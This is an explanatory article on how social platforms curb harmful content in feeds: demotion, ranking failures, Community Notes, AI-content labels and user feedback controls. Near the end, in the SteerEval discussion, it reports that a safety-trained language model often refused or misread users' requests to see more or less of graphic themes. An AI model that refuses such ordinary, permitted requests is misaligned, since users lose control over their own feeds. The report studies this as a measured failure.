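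The same advantage makes the classifier's misses more serious. The 2,000 borderline posts it failed to flag in the earlier example keep their full scores, and the feed shows the most engaging of them. Together, the missed posts may get far more than a fifth of the views that borderline posts had before. Creators who work out which borderline posts the classifier misses can also make more of them.

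Facebook didn't publish the research behind Zuckerberg's claim. Other evidence is consistent with the claim but concerns quality in general rather than closeness to a limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 internal Facebook analysis in which posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to count as low quality. They also cite a finding that each extra moral or emotional word made a message on Twitter 12% more likely to be shared. Participants in their workshop said the pattern was not universal and was stronger for politics and health. Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, denied that extreme content drives more engagement on YouTube.

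A platform can apparently offset the tendency of engagement-based ranking to favor low-quality posts. In the 2020 experiment with a roughly chronological feed, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The ordinary feeds used measures of quality that probably ranked such posts lower, though the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from demotions.

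### What YouTube's change achieved

YouTube reported in December 2019 that it had made over 30 changes since January. It said people in the United States were spending on average 70% less time watching borderline and harmfully misleading videos that they reached through recommendations and that came from channels they didn't subscribe to. The figure compares 28 days in September and October 2019 with when YouTube first acted in January.

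This is the company's own figure. It covers only the US and leaves out viewing that began with a search, a subscription or a link on another site. YouTube said such videos made up a fraction of 1% of US viewing, but it gave no number of hours and didn't explain how it decided which videos to count. If it used the same classifier that chose the videos to demote, any video the classifier missed would be absent from both of the totals being compared.

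Faddoul and colleagues checked the claim independently. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, they took the latest video from each of about 1,100 popular news and information channels and recorded the first 20 videos that YouTube suggested watching next. They then ran their classifier on each day's thousand most recommended videos, which accounted for more than 8 million recommendations in all. At the peak in late 2018, almost 10% of the recommendations led to conspiracy videos. The share fell to 3% by early June 2019, but only briefly.

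The researchers found YouTube's announcements mostly consistent with this trend. But recommendations beside popular videos reach more people, so they also weighted each recommendation by the views of the video it appeared beside. By this measure, the share of conspiracy videos rebounded after May 2019 and ended up only 40% lower than when YouTube announced the policy. They suggest that creators may have found ways around the system, or that YouTube may have replaced manual work with automation or relaxed its criteria.

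YouTube seems to have acted mostly on whole channels. Ten channels that together had received over 20% of the conspiracy recommendations before April 2019 later received less than 0.5%. Five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, together went from less than 0.5% to 25%. Most of these five mixed legitimate videos with conspiracy theories, and the researchers suspected that YouTube had exempted them as trusted sources. The researchers also saw no recommendations for conspiracy videos about the new coronavirus, although the site had many. They concluded that what YouTube demotes depends more on policy than on technology.

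The researchers collected recommendations without logging in, so their results don't cover feeds personalised for people who already watch conspiracy videos. Those people were likely to see more of these videos, and nobody outside YouTube could tell whether their recommendations improved as quickly as the logged-out ones.

A demoted video can also spread through other sites. Buntain and colleagues measured how often people posted links to YouTube videos on Twitter and Reddit after the January announcement, and compared this with a projection of the earlier trend. Sharing declined on both sites for the conspiracy videos that Faddoul and colleagues had identified and for videos from a group of politically extreme channels. An earlier study had found that these channels' share of YouTube's recommendations fell from 7.8% to 0.4% within weeks in February 2019.

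However, links to a wider set of videos from conspiracy-oriented channels increased on Reddit. YouTube may have pushed people towards milder videos of the same kind, or the channels may have adapted. The method can't separate the effect of YouTube's policy from the effects of other changes around the same date, and it measures sharing rather than viewing. YouTube doesn't reveal which videos it has demoted, so the researchers had to infer this from falling recommendations.

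YouTube extended the policy to all its markets by March 2021. It has since said it aims to keep views of borderline videos recommended from channels the viewer doesn't subscribe to below 0.5%.

### When demotions stop working

In October 2021 Facebook's engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. Posts from accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading false claims were getting up to 30% more views worldwide, because the feed was distributing them instead of suppressing them. The engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge subsided after a few weeks and then returned several times, until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022.

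The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) revealed the bug on 31 March, citing an internal report that called it a "massive ranking failure". Facebook had also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media, which, after the invasion of Ukraine, it had just promised to stop recommending. According to the report, the bug exposed up to half of all News Feed views to such possible risks.

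Meta confirmed the fault but disputed its importance. Its spokesman, Joe Osborne, said down-ranking had been inconsistent on five occasions, with small, temporary increases in Meta's internal metrics. He also said The Verge had "vastly overstated" the problem, according to The Jakarta Post's *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook* (2022). Both accounts could be accurate. A 30% rise for a small group of accounts might barely change the total for the whole site, and "half of all views" refers to views where something could have gone wrong, not views of harmful posts. Meta didn't publish the figures that would resolve the disagreement.

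The fault had been in the software since 2019 without any noticeable effect. Testing the classifier alone won't reveal such a failure, because the classifier can keep flagging the right posts while a later step fails to demote them. A platform needs to compare the number of views flagged posts get with the number for unflagged posts that had similar scores before demotion. If the two groups start to get similar numbers of views, demotion has stopped working.

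Exclusion can also fail. In February 2025 Instagram filled some users' Reels, its short-video feed, with killings, cruelty to animals and dead bodies. One user reported having just watched at least ten people die. LiFO's *Η Meta απολογείται για περιεχόμενο βίας και εικόνες νεκρών σωμάτων στο Instagram* quotes Meta's apology for an error that made Instagram recommend content it should have kept out. Meta denied that the error was connected to its loosening of moderation the month before. Users noticed this failure at once because the videos were so shocking, but a 30% rise in false stories is much harder to notice from a single feed.

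### Instagram's changes in India

In November 2026 Meta announced that over the past year it had changed Instagram's recommendations in India to show people less sexually suggestive and violent content from accounts they don't follow. Its newer AI models assess posts directly before Instagram recommends them, instead of relying on users to report or hide them. Meta also adjusted the models to catch more of what Indian users had said they didn't want. The posts stay on Instagram unless they break its rules or the law.

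As evidence, Meta says people in India now report recommended content "about half as often" as a year earlier, but it published no underlying numbers. A Hindi report by ETV Bharat on 17 November notes that Meta also didn't disclose how much content the change affected, what share of recommendations it filtered out, or how it calculated the fall in reports.

The method matters because the phrase has more than one meaning. Suppose users saw 100 million recommended posts a year ago and filed 10,000 reports. If they now see 100 million and file 5,000, each recommendation is half as likely to draw a report. If they now see 50 million and file 5,000, the total has halved, but each recommendation is as likely to draw a report as before. Reports could also fall because people gave up on reporting, and Meta mentions no comparison group that kept the old system.

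Even a well-measured fall in reports would reflect only one type of error, offensive posts that the classifier missed, because users can't report the absence of a post that it wrongly excluded. A system that excluded far too much would therefore do very well on this measure. Outlook India warns that automated systems can misjudge satire, news footage and political commentary, and says that Meta hasn't disclosed to what extent people review what its models flag.

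The announcement came five weeks after India's IT ministry asked Meta, on 10 October, to review its ranking so that misleading or out-of-context material didn't get disproportionate reach. The ministry was also concerned about footage of law-and-order incidents shown without enough context, during protests in Delhi over a revision of the electoral rolls. The Straits Times' *Meta says it tuned Instagram to curb suggestive, violent content in India* reported that Meta didn't link its changes to this request, and suggestive or violent posts aren't the same as misleading ones. But a classifier for violence could flag a genuine video of police beating a protester, and the person who posted it would see only that few strangers had watched it.

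### Demotion without notice

Critics call this kind of unseen demotion "shadow banning" and regard it as censorship. *A dual typology of social media interventions and deterrence mechanisms against misinformation* (2025) classifies reduced reach as less coercive than removal but hard to perceive. People can object when their post disappears because they know the platform acted. When a post gets few views, they can't easily tell whether it was demoted or readers weren't interested, so they may not know there is a decision to appeal. Governments could also exploit the difficulty of detecting demotion. Apar Gupta, founder of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, questioned the legal basis of the ministry's request to Meta and warned against arbitrary restrictions on lawful expression.

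Platforms reply that the posts remain available. YouTube said in 2019 that its policy balanced free speech with responsibility to users, since people could still find every permitted video. Platformer, using a phrase from the technologist Aza Raskin, describes this as limiting "freedom of reach" but not freedom of expression. On this view, nobody has a right to be recommended, and a feed that can show only a few posts has to rank the others lower for some reason. Zuckerberg also promised in 2018 that users would be able to turn off Facebook's filter for borderline content. Instagram's present setting in India offers less choice, because the most mature content stays out of recommendations whatever the user selects.

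The reply is a good answer to the charge that demotion silences people, but it is weaker where recommendations supply most of the audience. Faddoul and colleagues cite an estimate that recommendations account for about 70% of what people watch on YouTube. The reply also doesn't answer the complaint about notice, because a platform could lower a post's reach and still tell the author.

Platforms have a separate argument for secrecy. Facebook officials told The Verge that they hoped to explain demotions better but feared helping people game the system. The risk exists even if a platform tells authors only whether it has demoted a post, because a spammer could publish a hundred versions of the same post, see which ones weren't demoted, and use those.

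That argument doesn't apply to totals. A platform could publish how many posts it demoted and, from a random sample that people had checked, how many of them it should have left alone. Neither YouTube's account of its 70% fall nor Meta's account of Instagram in India includes such a figure.

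## Putting labels on content

A platform can also label a post without changing its score, using a warning, a note that adds missing context, or an "AI-generated" mark. The post's author can see a label, unlike a secret demotion.

A hidden tag, by contrast, is information about a post that only the ranking system uses. The classifiers that pick out borderline videos produce such tags. Cunningham and colleagues cite a case in which YouTube lowered the scores of videos it had classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time had fallen 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen relative to a holdout group. Viewers never saw the tags, so they were reacting only to a different selection of videos.

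When a fact-check rated a Facebook post false, Facebook added a visible warning to the post and demoted it. In 2020 the company said that 95% of people who saw such a warning chose not to view the post, according to Platformer. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have skipped it anyway.

### How a visible label changes the ranking

A label can affect ranking even if the value model has no term for it. People who read a warning may be less willing to like or share the post. The platform logs their responses, and the ranking model learns to predict less engagement.

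Suppose a post has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. With X's August weights of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, it scores 0.10. If a label lowers those chances to 6% and 0.9%, and the model's predictions change to match, the score falls to 0.075. But if the label starts an argument, so that the chance of a like falls to 6% while the chance of a reply rises to 2%, the score rises to 0.13. These probabilities are invented, but the second case is a real risk on X because a reply counts ten times as much as a like.

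How quickly this happens depends on the model's inputs. A model that receives a post's recent like and reply counts can react within hours. A model that receives the label can learn how people usually respond to labelled posts and lower its predictions as soon as a label appears, in which case the label is also a tag. A model that receives neither can learn only through retraining, and it will associate the poor response with an input it does receive, such as the author, so the author's accurate posts may lose some reach too.

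### How Community Notes chooses a note

On X, volunteers write the labels. In Community Notes, which X opened to the general public in October 2022, a contributor proposes a note on a post and other contributors rate whether it is helpful. X shows the note to everyone only if contributors who have usually disagreed in their past ratings agree that it is helpful.

In simplified form, the algorithm models each rating as h + v × p. Here p is the rater's position, which the algorithm infers from past ratings; v is how strongly the note appeals to one side; and h is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for sides. Suppose 80 raters are in group A (p = 1) and 20 are in group B (p = −1).

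| | Group A rating it helpful | Group B rating it helpful | All raters | v | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Note 2 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.7 |

Note 1 would win a simple vote because group A is larger. The algorithm ranks note 2 higher, since it has the higher h. X's real scores are on a different scale. The threshold for display on that scale was 0.4 when Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues collected their data for *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024).

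The algorithm has no information about what the two sides disagree about. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026), an opinion from the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, gives the example of a country where raters split over a soccer star. The algorithm would look for agreement between the player's fans and critics, even if the country's most dangerous conflict was about something else.

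Requiring agreement makes it harder for one side to publish a slanted note, but it also lets either side block an accurate one. Chuai and colleagues found that X displayed only 10.1% of proposed notes. The Board cites a study in which 74% of misleading posts with an accurate proposed note never showed it. It also cites a study that found 5–20% of raters, acting together, could suppress helpful notes they targeted.

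### What a note does once it appears

Chuai and colleagues studied 237,677 English-language posts from October 2022 to June 2024. They matched each post that received a note with a similar post whose proposed notes X never displayed, and compared how reposts changed in the two groups. Notes reduced later reposts by 62.0% on average. The effect grew from 38.6% in the first hour to 68.2% in the twelfth.

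In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) studied 40,078 posts from spring 2023, of which 6,757 received notes. They compared each post that received a note with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of several posts without notes. The control's views, likes, replies and reposts had closely tracked those of the post until the note appeared. Over the next 48 hours, posts with notes gained 46.1% fewer reposts, 44.1% fewer likes, 21.9% fewer replies and 13.5% fewer views than their controls.

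Both methods compare posts with displayed notes to posts on which raters didn't agree, and the two groups may differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Still, in both studies the groups followed similar paths before the notes appeared. X's randomised test also found that notes made people 25–34% less likely to like or repost misleading posts. The effect on the total can be larger than that test's count of individual decisions suggests, because preventing one repost also prevents the reposts that would have followed from it.

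The fall in views is the closest measure of lost reach, and it is much smaller than the fall in likes. Dividing one figure by the other suggests that each view became about 35% less likely to produce a like. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) reports that X doesn't automatically demote a post that gets a note. The fall in views must therefore result from people's responses, either because fewer reposts carried the post to new readers or because the ranking model predicted less interest. Slaughter and colleagues counted views from all sources together, so they couldn't separate these two effects.

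Notes also affect the post's author. Chuai and colleagues compared posts whose notes scored just above and just below the display threshold, and found that displaying a note roughly doubled the odds that the author deleted the post.

### Why total spread falls much less

Notes cut later reposts by about half, but most reposts happen before the note appears. In the data of Slaughter and colleagues, the average post would have received 2,234 reposts without a note. About 1,670 of these came before the note, leaving about 560 that it could affect. The note prevented 259 reposts, or 46% of those remaining but only 11.6% of the total.

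Chuai and colleagues found a similar gap, with notes reducing total reposts by 15.3% over the first 36 hours. Posts without displayed notes typically received half of their 36-hour reposts within 5.75 hours. By then, X had shown only 13.5% of the notes it would eventually display. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (2024) also found that notes reduced sharing by almost half once they appeared but total retweets by only 16–21%.

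The results by speed, again from Slaughter and colleagues, show how much the delay matters.

| Time from post to note | Change in later reposts | Change in total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | −49.6% | −24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | −44.1% | −12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | −38.8% | −4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | −6.2% | −0.1% |

In the slowest group, later views rose by 13.6% and replies by 27.0%, probably because the notes drew attention to old posts. Likes still fell, so people weren't endorsing the posts more, and *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts* (2024) found that notes made the replies angrier.

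The delay also helps explain why an earlier study appears to contradict the others. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found no evidence that introducing the programme significantly reduced engagement with misleading tweets. It measured the effect on overall engagement, including the early hours when few tweets had a note, whereas the large reductions in later studies apply only after a note appears.

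Chuai and colleagues estimate that total reposts would have fallen by 53.1% if every note had appeared two hours after its post. X has since begun automatically attaching notes to posts that reuse an image or link from a post with a note. Readers' comments could also give earlier warning, since *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) counted an average of 70 fact-checking comments before anyone created a note. X also allows AI systems to propose notes. Eight of them wrote 50.3% of the notes visible on X in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to figures from the news site Indicator cited in Mündges's *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (2026). AI writers can shorten the wait for a proposal, but raters must still agree on the note.

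### Meta's change from fact-checks to notes

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and introduce notes, using X's published algorithm. At the same time, it stopped demoting misinformation there. Platformer reported, however, that Meta had found in its own analyses that its classifiers could reduce the reach of hoaxes by more than 90%.

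A note doesn't reduce a post's distribution. Meta told the Oversight Board that it saw notes as a way to add context to any post, including opinions and posts by politicians, which fact-checkers didn't cover. Meta's *Community Notes PAO* (2026) adds that the company still removes misinformation likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to interfere with elections and other political processes.

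A penalty reduces a post's reach far more than a label does. Suppose a false post would otherwise get a million views. A penalty that cut its reach by 90% would leave 100,000. A note with the average effect that Slaughter and colleagues measured on X would leave about 945,000, roughly 590,000 before the note and 355,000 after it. The two estimates come from different companies and methods, so the comparison is rough, but no plausible correction would make the effects equal.

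The difference also favours labels when the platform is wrong. An accurate post would lose most of its audience through a mistaken penalty, but it would keep most of its views under a mistaken note, which people could read and disagree with.

Meta's published results don't show whether its notes reduce belief in false claims or their spread. In September 2026 the company said it had more than 1.4 million US contributors, who had produced over 50,000 notes, and that more than 200 million people in the US had seen one in July. Mündges compares the 50,000 notes with the 49 million pieces of content that received fact-check labels in the EU in 2025. The EU is a larger market, and Meta could automatically apply one fact-check to every copy of a claim, while each note covers a single post. The gap therefore reflects the copying of labels more than the number of claims people check.

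Meta says it now labels twice as many US posts a day with Community Notes as it did under fact-checking. That may be true, since the old programme was small: *To Evaluate Meta’s Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation* cites an estimate of 302 US fact-checks in January 2020. But the notes are mostly on different posts from the ones fact-checkers check. Among posts that the news agency AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025, Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact checking* (2026) found notes on only 3.0% of those on Instagram, compared with 20.5% of those on X. The Instagram posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud. Meta replied that its programme was newer than X's and needed time.

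Comparing the reach of false posts before and after January 2025 wouldn't isolate the effect of the notes, even with reliable data, because Meta removed the fact-check labels and the penalties at about the same time. To separate the effects of labels and penalties, Meta would have to randomly assign similar posts to receive a label, a penalty, both or neither. Meta began testing notes in sixteen Latin American countries in September 2026, but the public can't see contributors' notes during the test, and fact-checking continues. Mündges points out that Meta hasn't said what result would lead it to keep the fact-checkers.

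### Labels on AI-generated content

An "AI-generated" label describes how a post was made, whereas a note can explain what is wrong with it. A platform that uses the AI label to warn people about falsehood will sometimes flag accurate AI-written posts and miss false ones written by humans.

The evidence on how people respond to labels is mixed. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which messages about four policy proposals were labelled as written by AI, labelled as written by a human, or left unlabelled. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it. Even so, the labels had no significant effect on how much the messages changed people's views, how accurate they seemed, or whether people intended to share them.

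*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which tested an article on a representative sample of UK adults, found that an AI label made the article seem less accurate but had limited other effects. The paper suggests that earlier studies may have disagreed partly because they recruited volunteers, who can respond differently from the wider population. The label's wording also matters. Earlier research reviewed in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that people understood "AI Generated" as describing how the content was made, but took "Deepfake" or "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them.

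Labelling some posts may also make the rest look more trustworthy, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which posts without warnings gained credibility when other posts had them, even after researchers explained the labelling policy to participants. That research concerned warnings on disputed content, so it doesn't establish that AI labels have the same effect. The paper also cites an experiment suggesting that people judge a label by what they believe about the items around it. Humans wrote all the Airbnb profiles in the experiment, and an AI label reduced trust only when people thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles.

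When a platform labels AI-generated images, it would be reasonable for viewers to trust unlabelled ones somewhat more. If 100,000 of a million images are AI-generated and the platform labels 60,000 of them, the share of AI images among those without a label falls from 10% to about 4%. But viewers would also extend that trust to the 40,000 AI images left unlabelled, so anyone who wants to deceive people has a reason to make images that the detector misses.

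If an AI label doesn't change what people like or share, their responses give the ranking model nothing new to learn, and the post will keep its place in the feed. A platform that wants to recommend less AI-generated content would then have to turn the label into a hidden tag and lower the scores of tagged posts itself.

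## Letting users tell the system what they want

People can change their own feeds with user controls, so someone who is tired of AI-generated videos doesn't have to wait for the platform to demote them. YouTube, for example, puts "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" in a menu on each homepage recommendation.

### What a press of "not interested" can do

A platform can respond to a press in several ways, alone or in combination:

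- It can hide the video. This is certain to work, but only for that one video.
- It can filter out similar items, such as everything by the same creator or everything that a classifier assigns to the same topic. Later viewing doesn't weaken a filter, but a topic filter lets through whatever the classifier fails to recognise.
- It can add the press to the user's history. The effect then depends on the rest of the history. If a user has finished 200 AI-generated videos and pressed the button once, the press may change very little.
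- It can train a model to predict such presses, as X does. One press barely affects such a model, but millions of presses teach it what people tend to reject, and it can apply this to users who have never touched the button.

In each case, the user typically just sees the video disappear. If another AI-generated video turns up the next day, the user can't tell whether the platform applied the button press to a single video, weighed it against months of viewing, or didn't recognise the new video as AI-generated. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024) cites earlier research that found YouTube's feedback after a press vague. Some people in that research avoided the controls because they didn't know what the buttons would do, or thought they couldn't undo the effects.

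### Two audits of YouTube's buttons

Mozilla tested YouTube's feedback buttons with volunteers between December 2021 and June 2022. Its browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to recommended videos and randomly assigned each volunteer to a group. The button sent YouTube a different message for each group: a dislike, "not interested", "don't recommend channel", or a request to remove the video from the user's history. For a placebo group, it sent nothing. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* reports that 6,147 of the 22,722 participants rejected at least one video, for a total of 30,314 videos.

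Mozilla then paired each rejected video with the videos YouTube later recommended to the same person, and called a recommendation bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* gives the example of someone who rejects a vaccine-sceptical video and is then recommended a cat video, a music video and another vaccine-sceptical video. That makes three pairs, one of them bad. Research assistants judged 44,434 pairs, and a model estimated the similarity of the rest.

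According to Tubefilter (2022), the bad rate was 39% in the placebo group, 35% for both "not interested" and dislikes, 28% for removal from history, and 22% for "don't recommend channel". Tubefilter describes the 39% as a share of participants, but Mozilla's rate counts pairs of videos. The differences between the groups are more informative than the rates themselves, which aren't those of an ordinary feed because Mozilla mostly gave its assistants pairs chosen to cover a wide range of predicted similarity.

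In August 2022, Liu and colleagues ran 140 audit accounts, 139 of them successfully. They gave each account one of four topics: the alt-right, militant atheism, the US political left or the US political right. Each account watched 40 videos on its topic, for up to 30 minutes each, and then carried out one action 40 times. To test the "not interested" button, for instance, an account pressed it on the first homepage video from a channel on its topic, then refreshed the page. If the homepage had no such video, the account only refreshed.

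Over the viewing phase, alt-right content rose from an average of 2% of the top ten homepage recommendations to 20%, and atheism content rose from 11% to 37%. The increases for the other two topics were in between. Using "Not interested" then removed an average of 88% of the recommendations on each topic.

| Action | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
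|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike a recommended video | 12% | 30% |

The first column of numbers comes from Mozilla's *Does this button work?*. The second comes from Liu and colleagues, who had only five accounts for each combination of topic and action. For the alt-right accounts, "not interested" reduced the topic's share from 18% to zero, or from nine recommendations out of 50 to none. With so little data, the exact order of the buttons could be partly luck. The effect of "not interested" is much less likely to be luck, because it significantly reduced the share of all four topics, while accounts that only refreshed the page showed no significant change.

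### Why the audits disagree about "not interested"

The audit accounts could press the button up to 40 times against a single topic, whereas Mozilla looked at what followed the rejection of one video. Suppose each press removed 11% of the remaining unwanted recommendations. After 18 presses, about 12% (0.89¹⁸) would be left, a fall of 88%. Neither audit shows that presses add up in this way, but if they do, many weak presses could together have a strong effect.

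The accounts also behaved more consistently than people do. Once an account began pressing "not interested", it watched no more videos, and its whole run lasted less than six hours. Mozilla's volunteers went on using YouTube normally and may have watched more videos like those they had rejected. Mozilla acknowledges that such viewing could justify some of the recommendations it counted as bad.

Mozilla also recorded recommendations on the homepage and beside the video a person was watching. In the other audit, none of the actions had a significant effect on the recommendations beside a video. Liu and colleagues suggest that these recommendations depend more on the video being played than on the user's earlier actions. If so, including them would make every button look less effective.

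The definitions of an unwanted video probably explain why the channel button worked best in Mozilla's study. The videos most similar to a rejected one often come from the same creator, so blocking that creator removes many of them. But a topic such as the political left spans many channels. When accounts used "don't recommend channel", at most 2% of the homepage came from channels they had blocked, while 16–24% came from other channels on the topic. "Not interested" reduced both kinds of recommendation.

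YouTube spokeswoman Elena Hernandez told Gizmodo that YouTube's controls don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because that could create echo chambers. So a user who wants less of a subject will probably have to press "not interested" repeatedly and stop watching videos about it.

Users' impressions are closer to Mozilla's results. Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults, and those who had used the buttons on unwanted recommendations rated "don't recommend channel" 4.10 out of 5 and "not interested" 3.42. People can easily see that a channel has disappeared but may not notice that a topic has become rarer.

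### Who uses the controls

Many people don't know that some of the buttons exist. In the same survey, 94% knew about the dislike button, 56% about "not interested" and only 35% about "don't recommend channel". Among those who knew about "not interested" and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it.

On most platforms in the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues, no more than a few percent of users use any control other than following accounts. Some platforms have raised this share by introducing the controls to new users, prompting people during a session, or showing a button on each post. One platform increased participation as much as tenfold. Liu and colleagues report that Mozilla's volunteers were more than twice as likely to reject videos when they had the extension's visible button.

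Few people choose to leave a personalised feed either. Research on Twitter in 2022 put the share of users who opted out of its algorithmic feed at between 1% and 10%. For TikTok, a Commission official told Politico that 0.2% of users chose the non-personalised feed. 24 Chasa's *Еврокомисията обвини TikTok, че алгоритъмът му действа пристрастяващо на потребителите* and Világgazdaság both repeat the official's figure, so they are not independent estimates, and neither gives the period it covers or explains how TikTok counted a user as having chosen the option.

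A control's default setting can matter far more than whether the control exists. According to a 2021 internal Meta document quoted in a court case brought by Massachusetts, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch hiding on themselves, but 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default.

But 65% of the people whose counts Meta hid turned them back on, so people evidently do change a setting if they know about it and care enough. About a third seem to have accepted whichever default they got. A platform therefore can't infer from low use of a control that everyone else is happy with the feed, or from a popular default that everyone wanted it. The default matters especially for children because, according to internal Meta documents from 2022, young users rarely change their settings. Some told Meta that trying to change their notification settings was "overwhelming".

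### Learning from a few presses

A platform can learn a lot from feedback buttons even if few people press them. In 2022 Facebook found that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. At that rate, a site with a billion positive reactions would still have five million negative ones to train a model on.

Facebook trained a model to predict dislike from light negative feedback, such as a click on the X in the corner of a post, and used the predictions in ranking. People's answers to several survey questions improved relative to a control group: "worth your time" by 3.3%, "helps to understand political issues" by 3.9%, and "leads to useful political discussions" by 4.3%. What Facebook called viral inflammatory content became 8–10% less common.

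The improvement in survey results is better evidence than a fall in presses would have been, because the people who press the X aren't typical users. A model trained on their presses could have fitted the feed to a small, irritable minority. Surveys usually go to random samples, so the improvement suggests that other people disliked the same posts. But the figures come from an internal Facebook document, and Cunningham and colleagues don't report how long the test lasted or how it affected engagement.

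Once a user's feedback affects other people's feeds, users have a reason to manipulate it. A 2019 study found that some Twitter users reported posts or accounts, or dismissed posts with the X button, to help themselves or a cause. A platform can limit this by counting each person only once per author. If 50 people each press "not interested" on 100 posts by an author they want to suppress, the platform then records 50 objections instead of 5,000.

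Such a cap doesn't stop a campaign with 5,000 accounts that each press once. Some platforms have explored giving users trust scores based on, for example, how reliable their past reports were. A trusted user's report could lower a post's rank immediately, while reports from other users would go to a human reviewer first. Facebook also found it could identify low-quality content by combining diverse people's negative reactions to everything an account posted. As in Community Notes, requiring diversity makes it harder for one political side to attack the system.

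All these defences give less weight to some honest objections. Someone who presses the button 100 times a day may be a campaigner or may just have a terrible feed. A platform can limit the damage by letting every press count fully in that person's own feed, and applying the caps and trust scores only when it uses the press to rank posts for others.

### Instructions in plain language

A button press doesn't show what the person objected to. Someone who rejects a video of a flood may dislike the channel, disaster footage, or news in general. On 13 October 2026 Meta announced controls for Facebook that let people explain their objection in their own words.

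Facebook users can add and manage the topics they want in their main feed and in Reels with "Your algorithm", which opens from the menu on any post. After someone presses "interested" or "not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked, and they can type what they want more or less of. Meta says that large language models interpret these requests and that recommendations change within the same session. It combines the text with what it has inferred from likes, comments and viewing, so a request doesn't replace those signals. In its announcement, Meta gives no test results and doesn't say how long a request lasts or how much weight it has relative to behaviour.

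*You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) lists similar controls on other platforms: topic settings on Instagram, topic settings and keyword filters on TikTok, and a feature on Threads, Meta's text-based network, that lets people address the algorithm in a public post.

Participants in the 2024 workshop had expected language models to help because people's wishes are too varied for any fixed menu. But they doubted that users who rarely press a button would write whole sentences. They also pointed out that the system would need enough information about each post to act on a request.

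*SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) measured how well film recommenders follow such requests. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote a paragraph about a user's tastes based on 50 films from their history. The researchers then added a sentence asking for more or less of something, such as mysteries or films in which a dog dies. The model scored 100 films, half of which had that feature, based on their titles and short descriptions. The researchers compared how the films ranked before and after the request. They tested 19 genres and 75 content warnings, with ten users for each.

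Zhou and colleagues report the change in the probability that a film with the feature ranks above one without it. Since each film with the feature is ranked against 50 films without it, multiplying the change by 50 gives the average number of places such a film moved.

| | Asked for more | Asked for less |
|---|---|---|
| Genres | Up 5.5 places | Down 3.3 places |
| Content warnings | Up 1.6 places | Down 0.8 places |
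| Genres, with the feature stated for every film | Up 8.3 places | Down 7.5 places |
| Content warnings, with the feature stated for every film | Up 6.1 places | Down 8.6 places |

For comparison, moving all 50 films from a random order to the bottom of the list would lower them by 25 places on average. The recommender usually moved films in the right direction, but so little that a user who asked to avoid a distressing subject would hardly have noticed. For "the dog dies", films fell by less than a tenth of a place on average.

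The last two rows show that the model had mostly failed because it didn't know which films contained the unwanted scene. When Zhou and colleagues stated in each description whether the film had such a scene, requests to avoid films with content warnings worked about ten times as well. A video platform has the same problem if it relies on titles and captions.

When films were ranked by comparing their vectors with the profile's, much as X does at retrieval, the films that users had asked to see less of rose by 2.4 places on average. After a request such as "no horror", the profile mentions horror, so its vector moves closer to those of horror films. A platform that handled written requests this way at retrieval could fetch more of what the user had rejected.

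Safety training caused another problem. Zhou and colleagues left out 53 of the 128 content warnings because the model often refused or badly misunderstood the request, especially when they asked for more of a graphic or prejudiced theme. A user who wants to avoid such a theme also has to name it, and an overcautious model may react to the name and overlook the request to avoid it.

Facebook could get far better results, because it can use larger models than this, train them for the task and analyse the videos themselves. Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether a request's effect lasts as the person keeps using the service.

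### When the instruction and the behaviour conflict

Suppose someone asks for fewer disaster videos and the platform treats this as one signal among others. The request subtracts 5 from the user's score for that subject, and each disaster video they watch adds 1. After a flood in their region, they watch five such videos, and the score is back where it started. If the platform had instead applied the request as a filter, watching those videos would not have weakened it, and it would have stayed in place until the user removed it.

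Trattner, who researches news recommenders, argues that an explicit removal or pause should last as long as the user was told it would. He imagines someone who spends two weeks reading about an illness because a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing stories about the illness. People also finish videos because they are frightened or want to check whether a claim is true, so finishing a video doesn't mean they want more like it.

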